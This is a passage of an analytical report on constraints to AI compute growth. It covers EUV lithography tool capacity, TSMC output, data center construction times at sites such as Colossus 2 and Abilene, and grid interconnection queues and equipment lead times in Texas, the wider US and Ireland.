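Patel bases his estimate of what the world's EUV tools could produce in 2030 on the same gigawatt of Rubin chips, which needs about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from the 5-nanometer process, and additional wafers for memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, which makes 1.1 million passes. He puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million. The 5-nanometer wafers would add only 120,000 passes even at 20 each, so his total implies roughly five passes for each memory wafer.

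He assumes that a tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over a year, it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes.

Two million passes keep about 3.4 tools busy for a year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Those tools cost around $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs around $50 billion.

Chipmakers owned 250–300 EUV tools in early 2026. Patel expects ASML to deliver 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 700 tools could make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if all of them were used only for AI.

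ASML's latest results support Patel's starting figure. The company sold 17 EUV tools in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year. They brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, somewhat less than the $300–400 million he quotes.

His forecast for later years now looks too low. In March he said that even a very aggressive expansion would take ASML only a little past 100 tools a year by 2030. By October, ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). If those increases apply to EUV tools, annual production would rise from 70 to 91 and then to 118.

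The change also weakens one of Patel's reasons for expecting slow growth, which was that chip suppliers didn't believe the forecasts for AI. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, now says the largest chipmakers expect demand for their products to exceed supply through at least 2028 and are building faster as a result.

ASML still has to make the machines. Each one contains about 18 mirrors that focus the light. The mirrors consist of many extremely thin layers, and a small defect in any layer can ruin a mirror. Patel guesses that Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors, has fewer than a thousand people doing this work, all of them highly specialised. For ASML to make 118 machines a year, Zeiss would need to produce more than 2,100 mirrors.

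The speed of each tool makes an even bigger difference to the estimate. ASML rates the NXE:3800E, one of its recent models, at 220 wafers an hour, nearly three times Patel's figure of 75. That rating assumes a standard dose of light, but chipmakers often use more for the finest layers, which slows the tool down. Many of the 700 tools would also be older models. Patel's figure could be a fair average for actual production, but he doesn't explain where it comes from. For simplicity, he also ignores future improvements, although ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts and customers are buying upgrades for the tools they already own.

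| Change to Patel's assumptions | Tools in 2030 | Tools per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year if all served AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 700 | 3.5 | 200 |
| Tools delivered in 2030 are not yet in use | 600 | 3.5 | 171 |
| ASML makes 91 tools in 2027 and 118 a year from 2028 | 790 | 3.5 | 226 |
| Each tool handles 100 wafers an hour | 700 | 2.6 | 267 |
| Each tool handles 220 wafers an hour | 700 | 1.2 | 587 |

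AI will not get all of this output, because chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV tools too. If it got half, every figure in the last column would halve. Patel compares his 200 gigawatts with the goal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. OpenAI would need about a quarter of the total to meet that goal.

Patel says the United States will add roughly 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026. At an estimated three and a half EUV tools per gigawatt, those chips need about 70 tools, or a quarter of the number that existed at the start of the year. AI companies in other countries need additional tools. AI chip output can still grow by taking EUV time from other products, but that gain can happen only once. After that, growth would have to come from more tools, faster tools and better chip designs. Patel forecasts that the number of tools will grow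 by about 20% a year. To keep up the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in AI computing power, faster tools and better designs would each year have to roughly double the computing power that one tool can produce.

### What chipmakers can speed up

TSMC can raise output before its new fabs open by converting older 5-nanometer lines to 3-nanometer production and by using spare capacity on one process to support another. It normally stops expanding a process once it reaches the planned capacity, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometer chips.

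These measures have helped TSMC grow faster than it expected. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports the latest increase in the company's revenue forecast. None of the new 3-nanometer fabs will open before 2027. Part of the forecast increase may come from higher prices, and growing 2-nanometer production also contributes.

Shifting capacity away from phones can also increase the output of AI chips. TSMC's figures suggest that some phone capacity remains to be shifted, although Patel thinks this option is used up. Phones fell from 26% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 22% in the second, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 61% to 66%. If TSMC could move all its remaining phone business to high-performance computing, that category would grow by a third, but phone makers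 would get no chips from TSMC. AI computing power has recently been growing by a third in less than four months.

Raising yield, the share of chips that work, gives more usable chips from the same wafers. If a new process goes from 60% yield to 80%, output rises by a third with no added tools. The gains are largest early in the production ramp-up. Packaging has little room left for such gains, because TSMC's yield on large CoWoS units is already above 98%.

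A more drastic option is to make AI chips on the older 7-nanometer process, which doesn't need EUV tools. Patel thinks this could happen if computing became valuable enough, but he doesn't expect it. Each of these chips does less work, so a company has to divide a model among more of them. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip but at only about one terabyte a second between chips, so the system loses more speed than comparing single chips would suggest.

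Customers can also look for another manufacturer. Changing who packages the chip may be fairly quick. Wei said he hoped that EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS, would succeed because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Moving production of the chip itself takes much longer, about five years by Wei's estimate, because the customer has to learn the new manufacturer's process, try it with test chips and design a product for it, while the manufacturer prepares the capacity.

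## How long data centers take to build

A data center usually takes less time to build than the factory that makes its chips. The fastest gigawatt site so far took about 16 months from the first land clearing, and single buildings have opened in much less time. Published build times depend heavily on the chosen start date, and they mostly describe projects that succeeded.

### From cleared land to live servers

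A developer first needs land, permits and a source of power. American local governments typically require building, water and air permits. Most data centers need the air permit because they keep diesel generators for emergencies. Crews then clear and level the ground, pour foundations, raise a steel frame and close the roof. They install cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation outside the building. The substation lowers grid power to a usable voltage. Inside, they fit out the halls, install racks of servers and connect them to a network.

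Most of these steps have to follow one another within a single building, but they overlap on a campus of several buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows this overlap at a site in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In a satellite image from September 26, 2025, the first building looked finished and crews were still working on the second. The third had some of its chillers and the fourth had a roof. A gas power plant and a large substation were still under construction. Some steps overlapped even inside the first building. Oracle began delivering racks in June, about three months before the interior work was due to finish.

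### How Epoch AI measures the time

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how long the largest American data centers take to build. For each site, it dates the start of visible land clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and the day total power capacity reaches one gigawatt. Satellite images don't show the inside of a building, so Epoch AI assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, it uses the date when there is evidence of both.

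The dates are approximate because sharp satellite images are infrequent, and bad weather can hide a site from the satellites that take coarser pictures about every three days. Some companies also call a data center "operational" when the power is on, and others when the chips are running. Capacity is harder to estimate than dates because Epoch AI often has to infer it from the size and number of cooling units. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

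Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for data centers to reach a gigawatt of power capacity from the start of construction. None of the tracked sites had reached a gigawatt by then, so the range depended on forecasts. The one-year figure was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Epoch AI expected five sites to pass a gigawatt in 2026, a forecast that can be checked against its data from November 2026.

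| Site | Forecast date for one gigawatt | Date reached | Months from first land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 29 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by late November 2026 | Unfinished |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not by late November 2026 | Unfinished |

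The forecasts were for total power, while the newer data give IT power. The dates when sites reached the forecast power are therefore based on IT power plus Epoch AI's usual overhead, which is 20% for the big cloud companies and 40% for others. For Abilene, the calculation uses Epoch AI's more specific figure of 147 megawatts per building.

All five sites missed the forecast. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four. In late November, Epoch AI estimated IT power at 676 megawatts for Prometheus and 636 for the Fayetteville site, which it now calls Fairwater Atlanta. With overhead, the totals are roughly 810 and 760 megawatts. Some of the delay may reflect better estimates rather than slower building, especially at Fayetteville, which Epoch AI had described as a borderline case. Abilene also counts as finished only provisionally, because Oracle has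 confirmed delivery of six of the site's eight buildings, and those six draw only about 880 megawatts.

That leaves three sites that took between 16 and 29 months. Nobody can yet check the slow end of the old range, because those sites are unfinished. Epoch AI's entries for Meta's Hyperion site begin in December 2024, and it projects the site's first computing capacity for January 2028. The largest site on its list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is planned to reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028, but construction of its second phase paused in January 2025.

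The choice of starting date can matter more than any of these delays. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and records no computing there until June 2025. The first buildings therefore took seven months by the first account and sixteen by the second. Patel's example of an Amazon data center built in eight months may be based on the shorter count.

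### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

Computing capacity at the largest data center has grown faster than power capacity. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year.

The main reason is that newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. In September 2024, xAI's first Colossus site had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 megawatts of IT power, or about 720 per megawatt. Abilene has about 1,240 per megawatt, roughly 70% more than Colossus had a little over two years earlier.

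That improvement is less than 30% a year, while the gap between the computing and power trends implies more than 40%. The difference could easily be noise, because the computing trend rests on only ten observations from a handful of sites, several of which set the record more than once. When the institute randomly varied the sizes and dates within plausible errors, most of the resulting growth rates lay between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, and the low end of that range is no faster than the growth in power.

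The records for IT power and computing capacity can also belong to different sites, because companies use different chips. New Carlisle has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, since Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 chips while Oracle uses newer Nvidia chips at Abilene. The ten-month figure is the relevant one for planning power lines and substations, while the seven-month figure is relevant to how large a model a company could train at one site.

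Epoch AI expected a pause after mid-2026, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected growth to return to trend as QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Hyperion opened. But Colossus 2 has kept growing, and by late November it had 1,246 megawatts of IT power, more than New Carlisle, and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Extending the June trend line gives about 1.4 million for that date, so the record was still on trend.

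### xAI's Colossus sites

The two Colossus sites are the usual examples of how fast a company can build. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux building in Memphis. On September 2, 131 days later, the building held 100,000 H100 chips. Its computing capacity had doubled by the following February.

xAI saved time by converting an existing building, and it didn't wait for the grid. The site opened with a grid connection of 8 megawatts and a dozen or so gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. Eight megawatts would have run about 6% of the equipment in place that September. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and xAI had asked for another 150, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. If xAI had waited for that supply,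 the first 100,000 chips would have started months later.

Colossus 2 is much larger, but it too had a head start. Baxtel's *xAI*, a directory entry, records that xAI paid $80 million for a property with a warehouse of a million square feet. Land clearing beside the existing building began at the end of February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives these dates for what followed:

- October 2025: the first cluster, of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, is running on 239 megawatts of IT power.
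- April 2026: a second cluster of similar size brings the site to 490 megawatts.
- June 2026: a further expansion nearly doubles it to 946 megawatts.

Most of the electricity comes from turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant there in July 2025, and that state regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* says that xAI rented turbines to move faster than its competitors. Environmental and civil rights groups have taken legal action over xAI's use of unpermitted generators.

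A company that wanted to match the 16 months would need a large empty building, a disused power plant nearby, turbines for rent and a cooperative regulator. It could buy some of these, but only a limited number of old power plants are within a few miles of a suitable warehouse.

### Stargate at Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer, Crusoe, put up new buildings on cleared land, so the site is a better guide to ordinary construction times. Work on the first two of eight buildings began at the end of May 2024.

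| Buildings | Start of operation | Total IT power at the site | Months since land clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 103 MW | 16 |
| 2 | December 2025 | 206 MW | 19 |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 (estimate) | 412 MW | 24 |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 618 MW | 27 |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 (estimate) | 824 MW | 29 |

Crusoe took 16 months to build the first 103 megawatts of capacity and 13 more to build the other 721. Each building still took well over a year, but Crusoe worked on several at once.

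Abilene also had a 200-megawatt substation before construction began. It had been there since 2022 and, after an expansion in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. The other six needed more power, and the new one-gigawatt substation was still unfinished in January 2026, more than a year and a half after land clearing began. Without the old substation, the first building might have had to wait for the new one or rely entirely on its own gas plant.

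The table is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published in April, counted four buildings as operating. The institute later moved the start dates of the third and fourth to late May because Oracle had said on April 22 that only 200 megawatts were running. The fourth building had a roof by late September 2025, so it took at least eight months from roof to operation, much longer than the standard 150 days. In mid-January it still lacked about a fifth of its chillers. The institute assumed that the last two buildings would follow the third one's timetable.

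OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project with Crusoe. A list of OpenAI's plans would show a cancellation, even though construction went ahead for another customer.

### Delays and refusals

Many data centers open late. *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (Semafor, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Sightline Climate for 110 data centers due to open in 2025. Of these, 26% ran late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates. If the two groups don't overlap, about 40 of the 110 missed their original date. Sightline expected delays at 30–50% of the projects due in 2026, mainly because of limited power and possible shortages of grid equipment such as transformers. The percentages are shares of projects, so a small site delayed by a month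 counts the same as a gigawatt site delayed by two years.

Companies can't always overcome local opposition by paying more. Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the seven Stargate sites, has banned future data centers. By April 2026 the site had some cleared land but no large-scale data center construction, and Epoch AI gave no completion date. Residents have also opposed the Stargate site in Michigan. The Week's *Data centers*, a digest of press commentary, reports that Google stopped work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and that permitting delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt.

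A single refusal could threaten Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in southern New Mexico, even though it is already under construction. Cleanview dates the start of work to September 2025 and found nothing built above ground by April 2026. The plan is for four buildings with 1.75 gigawatts of IT power by the end of 2028. The developers plan to generate all their own electricity, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which would need a large supply of natural gas.

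State regulators then blocked the gas pipeline meant to serve the site. Oracle, which is to lease the buildings for 18 years, responded with a force majeure notice, a declaration that events beyond its control may keep it from meeting a contract. The notice protects Oracle financially if the project is late or never finished, but doesn't mean Oracle has given up on it. In June, Epoch AI had seen extensive earthworks and structural work on the main buildings. Its November 6 ranking still listed the site for completion in 2028 and did not mention the pipeline.

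### Whether record sites are typical

Lists of completed sites make construction look faster than it is. Suppose developers start ten sites on the same day. Three take 18 months, four take 36 months, and three never open. After two years, the average build time of completed sites is 18 months. After four years it is 28 months, which still leaves out the three sites that never open.

The data on gigawatt sites have both problems. Construction of the three finished sites began in 2024 or 2025, so a site that started alongside them and needs 3.6 years can't be finished yet. Epoch AI also includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. The rule suits estimates of future capacity, but it excludes most failed projects from the data.

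Some of the institute's other entries suggest that less famous sites take longer to build. Colossus 2 began operating within eight months of land clearing, and Abilene and New Carlisle took about 16 months. Google's site in Midlothian, Texas, had no capacity in its first entry, for October 2024, and opened about 18 months later. The June 2026 data projected 22 months from first entry to first operation for Google's Kansas City site and 27 months for its Fort Wayne site. The Google intervals are only roughly comparable with the others, because the first entry may not mark the start of work. Google can afford to build quickly, so lack of money is unlikely to explain the longer times.

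The record sites are also a small part of the total. Epoch AI's database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the five largest sites account for 28% of the database's 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

Estimates for all planned data centers are much less favorable than the record sites suggest. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers proposals for sites of more than 100 megawatts. The institute, which advises data center operators, expects half of the proposed sites to be built and half of those built to reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be used. That looks too low on its own assumptions, because the completed sites that fall short would still use some power. If those sites reached half of their planned power on average, and all the proposed sites were the same size, the total would be 37.5%.

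According to *The Week*, Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data center capacity may be built in the near term. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since first-time developers are responsible for almost half of the American pipeline. Even so, Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals in the first half of 2026, each for more than 100 megawatts.

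A forecaster who adds up announced gigawatts should therefore cut the total by at least half. Epoch AI's list already leaves out the weakest projects, so a forecaster who starts from it should cut less, but should still expect many of the sites to open several months late.

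## How long a grid connection takes

Sightline Climate expected limited power to delay many of the data centers due in 2026, and much of the wait for power is spent waiting for a grid connection. Two *interconnection queues*, the lists of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection, are often confused in published figures. One is for power plants that would supply the grid, and the other is for *large loads*, customers such as data centers that draw enough power to need their own grid study.

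The best-documented wait for a grid connection is the one for power plants, which is about five years. It affects data centers indirectly, because a region that adds large customers eventually needs more generation. But a data center can connect before any new plant opens if existing plants have enough spare capacity.

### Power plants

A power plant developer starts by filing a request with the grid operator or the local utility. Engineers then study which lines and equipment the new plant would overload and estimate what the upgrades would cost. If the developer accepts its share of that cost, the two sides sign an *interconnection agreement*, a contract that sets the operating terms and divides the costs. After crews build the plant and the upgrades, the plant starts selling power.

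The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collects data on the queue for grid connections from grid operators and utilities that cover about 98% of American generating capacity. The latest edition runs to the end of 2025. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time from request to operation was more than five years.

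Studies and negotiations therefore seem to take more than half of the total, though the two medians cover different projects. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in the previous edition of the lab's *Queued Up*, found that the median time from agreement to operation has also grown, from 11 months for plants completed in 2007 to 35 months for those completed in 2024. In California, where solar plants often took more than four years, they attribute most of this to finding a buyer for the power, getting permits, waiting for transmission lines and other problems outside the queue, which faster studies would not solve.

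Large plants wait longer than small ones, with a median of 18 months for projects under 5 megawatts and 56 months for those of 200 megawatts or more. Texas is faster than most regions. Since 2010, the average time from request to agreement has been about 23 months there and about 35 elsewhere. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), connects a plant without first upgrading the wider network, then tells some plants to produce less when the lines are full.

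Most requests for a grid connection never lead to a plant. By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was in operation and 75% had been withdrawn. More than 40% of projects that sign a connection agreement later withdraw, when studies for other projects already include them.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, tried to fix this in 2023 with a rule called Order 2023. Grid operators now study requests in groups and give priority to projects that are ready to build. Developers have to pay higher deposits and show that they control 90% of the land they need before they apply.

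There are some signs that waits are getting shorter. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, the data company that works with Berkeley Lab, reports that plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025.

That figure mostly reflects the past. A plant that opened in spring 2026 after a 4.8-year wait had applied in 2021, before Order 2023 existed. The median also depends on the mix of projects. Batteries and Texan projects tend to connect quickly, so it will be lower in a half-year when many of them open, even if the wait for each kind of project is unchanged. Like the build times of finished data centers, the median leaves out projects that never open, and on past rates most projects never do.

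Withdrawals give an earlier signal. Developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. In May, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, removed 353 requests from 2022 and 2023 because their developers had not reapplied under its new process. Those requests had all waited longer than 21 months and would have pushed the median up, so waits elsewhere must have fallen enough to outweigh them.

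The queue has also shrunk, from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 at the end of 2025. Better rules are only one possible reason. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) links the heavy withdrawals of late 2025 partly to changes in tax law, and to large groups of projects reaching the point where developers had to commit or leave. Meanwhile, Interconnection.fyi counted 305 gigawatts of gas projects in mid-2026, up 23% in six months.

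### Large loads

A data center developer applies to the local utility, stating the site's location and how much power it needs. Engineers then simulate failures, such as losing a transformer and then a power line, to see whether the grid could still serve everyone with the new customer connected. If it couldn't, they work out which upgrades would fix the problem. The utility and the developer agree on who pays, the developer puts up a deposit, and crews build the lines and substations. The last step is *energisation*, when the grid operator lets the site start drawing power, often in stages.

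Ryan McEntush, in an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says without giving a source that fully connecting a large data center can take 5 to 10 years. Some of the largest sites have connected much faster, though Abilene opened its first building with help from an existing substation. McEntush also says that dividing the cost of grid upgrades is often the slowest part. An upgrade for one data center may benefit existing customers too, and if the data center never opens, those customers may have to pay the full cost.

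Berkeley Lab's figures don't cover large loads, so the evidence for this queue comes mainly from individual regions, most importantly Texas. At the end of 2024, the Texas large-load queue held 63 gigawatts. By mid-2026 it held 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Record demand on ERCOT, the main Texas grid, is 91 gigawatts, set in July 2026.

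Developers can't build all the data centers in the Texas queue soon. Building them would take five years of data center construction across the whole country, even at the rate SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2030.

Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The queue for grid connections includes the usual duplicate requests, many projects with no customer yet, and some from developers who have never built a data center. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests in Texas and prove that they control their site.

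A place in the queue is still cheap. Under rules that took effect in October 2026, a developer pays a $100,000 study fee and a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt. That is about 0.1% of the $50 billion that Patel estimates for a finished gigawatt of AI computing. If a project falls two years behind, ERCOT can give its capacity to someone else, but the developer forfeits only 20% of the deposit, plus whatever the utility has already spent. Under an earlier draft of the rules, developers who withdrew would have lost 80% of what remained after the utility's costs. Easier refunds encourage developers to withdraw weak projects, but they also make speculative requests less risky.

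ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, used to study large loads one at a time, under rules designed for 40 to 50 of them. By mid-November 2025, it had received 225 new requests that year. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a method in which ERCOT studies all qualifying loads of 75 megawatts or more together and divides the available capacity among them. About 205 gigawatts of requests were eligible for the first round, known as Batch Zero.

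ERCOT planned to begin the study by September 2, 2026 and finish it in April 2027. Developers would then sign agreements by June 2027 and receive a certain number of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032. A developer in the first round would therefore wait at least a year and a half from mid-2026 for any power, and possibly more than five years for the full amount.

### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking an ERCOT connection and barred further approvals until the audit was complete. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, water and power use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. As of June, only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey about their use of resources.

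ERCOT then suspended Batch Zero. It also stopped giving data centers of 75 megawatts or more approval to energise, including 17 that had completed every other step with ERCOT. Those 17 sites lost time immediately, while a site years from completion may lose none if it catches up later. The order may not have applied to sites that never connect to ERCOT. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests that these could include sites that run entirely on their own power and sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties that belong to other grids.

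In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and other permits for data centers. The environmental pause ended first. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the agency resumed normal reviews in November, after learning that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how the projects would affect nearby communities. Kern reports that the first permit after that seems to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

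Abbott lost his bid for re-election on November 3. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that the winner, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes new protections. She takes office on January 19, 2027. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. It also describes a bill, with 15 state senators as authors, that would set rules on cooling, water, the grid and tax breaks from September 2027.

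By December 3, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and discuss it with the commission on December 17. It had asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, and only six had agreed.

The pause has probably delayed Batch Zero by at least four months. ERCOT had allowed eight months from sorting the projects to publishing the results, and it suspended the process just before the sorting was due. If it restarted on December 17 and still took eight months, the results would come in mid-August 2027 instead of April. A moratorium under Hinojosa could add to the delay. But if the audit removes many speculative projects, the study will cover fewer projects, and some of the real ones could get power sooner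 than they would have without the audit.

### Federal rules

FERC has no authority over ERCOT's connection rules, but it regulates most of the other large grid operators. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with a less sweeping order that requires each grid operator either to show that its existing rules deal adequately with large loads or to propose new ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load*, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

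PJM had already begun to change its rules. It wanted to be able to cut off electricity to large loads that had not brought matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), the commission said that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. States oversee the utilities that serve final customers, while FERC oversees the interstate lines that bring power to those utilities, and a large data center depends on both. A developer comparing regions therefore has to compare different sets of rules, some of which are still changing.

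### Ireland's restrictions around Dublin

Ireland had the same problem earlier, on a much smaller grid. Data centers, which are mostly around Dublin, increased their share of the country's metered electricity use from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, according to the Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each data center applying for a connection by its location, whether it could generate its own power and whether it would cut demand when supply was short. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then indicated that it did not expect to offer new data center connections in the Dublin area until 2028.

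A new applicant in Dublin faced a wait of about six years before the usual process could begin. Paying more would not have secured a connection, though a developer could build elsewhere in Ireland or abroad. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that makes new connections possible but requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match the power they want to draw. Officials in both Ireland and Texas stopped approvals because they could no longer tell how they would serve everyone who had applied.

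### Transformers and switchgear

An approved site still needs a substation, where *transformers* lower the voltage and *switchgear*, a set of switches and circuit breakers, disconnects equipment when something goes wrong. Utilities also need transformers and switchgear for upgrades elsewhere on the network.

Before 2020, a buyer could usually get a large transformer in about a year. The US Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2012) gave typical lead times of 5 to 12 months from American factories and 6 to 16 months from foreign ones. The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to about 120 weeks by 2024, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The largest units took 80 to 210 weeks, or up to about four years. High-voltage circuit breakers, which had once taken months, commonly took two years or more. These waits may have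 changed since 2024.

Manufacturers build most large transformers for a particular voltage and site. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, and the cores need a grade of steel that few mills produce. A manufacturer that wants to expand has to train workers and add test equipment, and it may fear that demand will fall again before the investment pays off. ASML's suppliers had the same worry about demand for AI chips.

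A large transformer costs several million dollars, and a data center needs one because servers can't run at the voltage of a transmission line. At Patel's figure for rent, a gigawatt site that is otherwise ready loses about $27 million for each day it waits for a transformer, which is more than the transformer's price. If the transformer factory has no spare capacity, paying extra for earlier delivery only delays another buyer's order.

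The best defence against long equipment lead times is to order early. A developer can reserve production slots with manufacturers before choosing a site, or use a standard design that would fit several sites. Utilities may be slower to order, because a regulator can refuse to let them charge customers for equipment they turn out not to need. Early orders can also help identify real projects. ERCOT planned to check purchase orders for equipment with long lead times when it decided which data centers belonged in Batch Zero.

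### Flexible connections

Utilities build their networks for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, typically on very hot or very cold days. At other times, many lines have spare capacity. A data center with a *flexible connection* agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of capacity. In exchange, it may be able to connect before the utility finishes the upgrades needed to serve it at peak hours. ERCOT already does something similar with power plants, which is one likely reason they get their agreements faster in Texas.

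In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create new services for data centers located beside a power plant. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes an interim service that lets a site draw whatever power the grid can spare until grid upgrades are complete. Two other services limit how much power a site may draw, so that it doesn't have to pay for a connection sized for its full demand.

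Texas has approved similar terms for individual sites. In May 2026 the commission allowed CyrusOne to build a 760-megawatt data center next to a gas plant, provided that it can cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a request from ERCOT. Senate Bill 6 also requires utilities to be able to cut off large new loads during emergencies. This protects other customers, but it doesn't move any site up the queue because it applies to nearly every large new one.

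*What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (Savalia, 2026) argues that customers who are ready to cut their electricity use will get power faster. A site with this kind of flexible connection still needs a study and a substation. It saves only the time it would otherwise spend waiting for network upgrades after it is ready to draw power.

The original schedule for Batch Zero allows a rough estimate. Suppose equal numbers of sites were due to reach full power each year from 2028 to 2032. Suppose also that a flexible connection would let each site draw full power outside peak hours as soon as its own buildings and substation were ready.

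| Full power with an ordinary connection | Years saved if the site is ready in 2028 | Years saved if the site is ready in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 1 | 0 |
| 2030 | 2 | 1 |
| 2031 | 3 | 2 |
| 2032 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 1.2 |

On these assumptions, a flexible connection saves one to two years on average and up to four in the best case. ERCOT has not published how the allocations would be spread over the years, so the true average could be higher or lower. The table also shows that a site loses a large part of this gain if a late transformer delays its own substation from 2028 to 2029.

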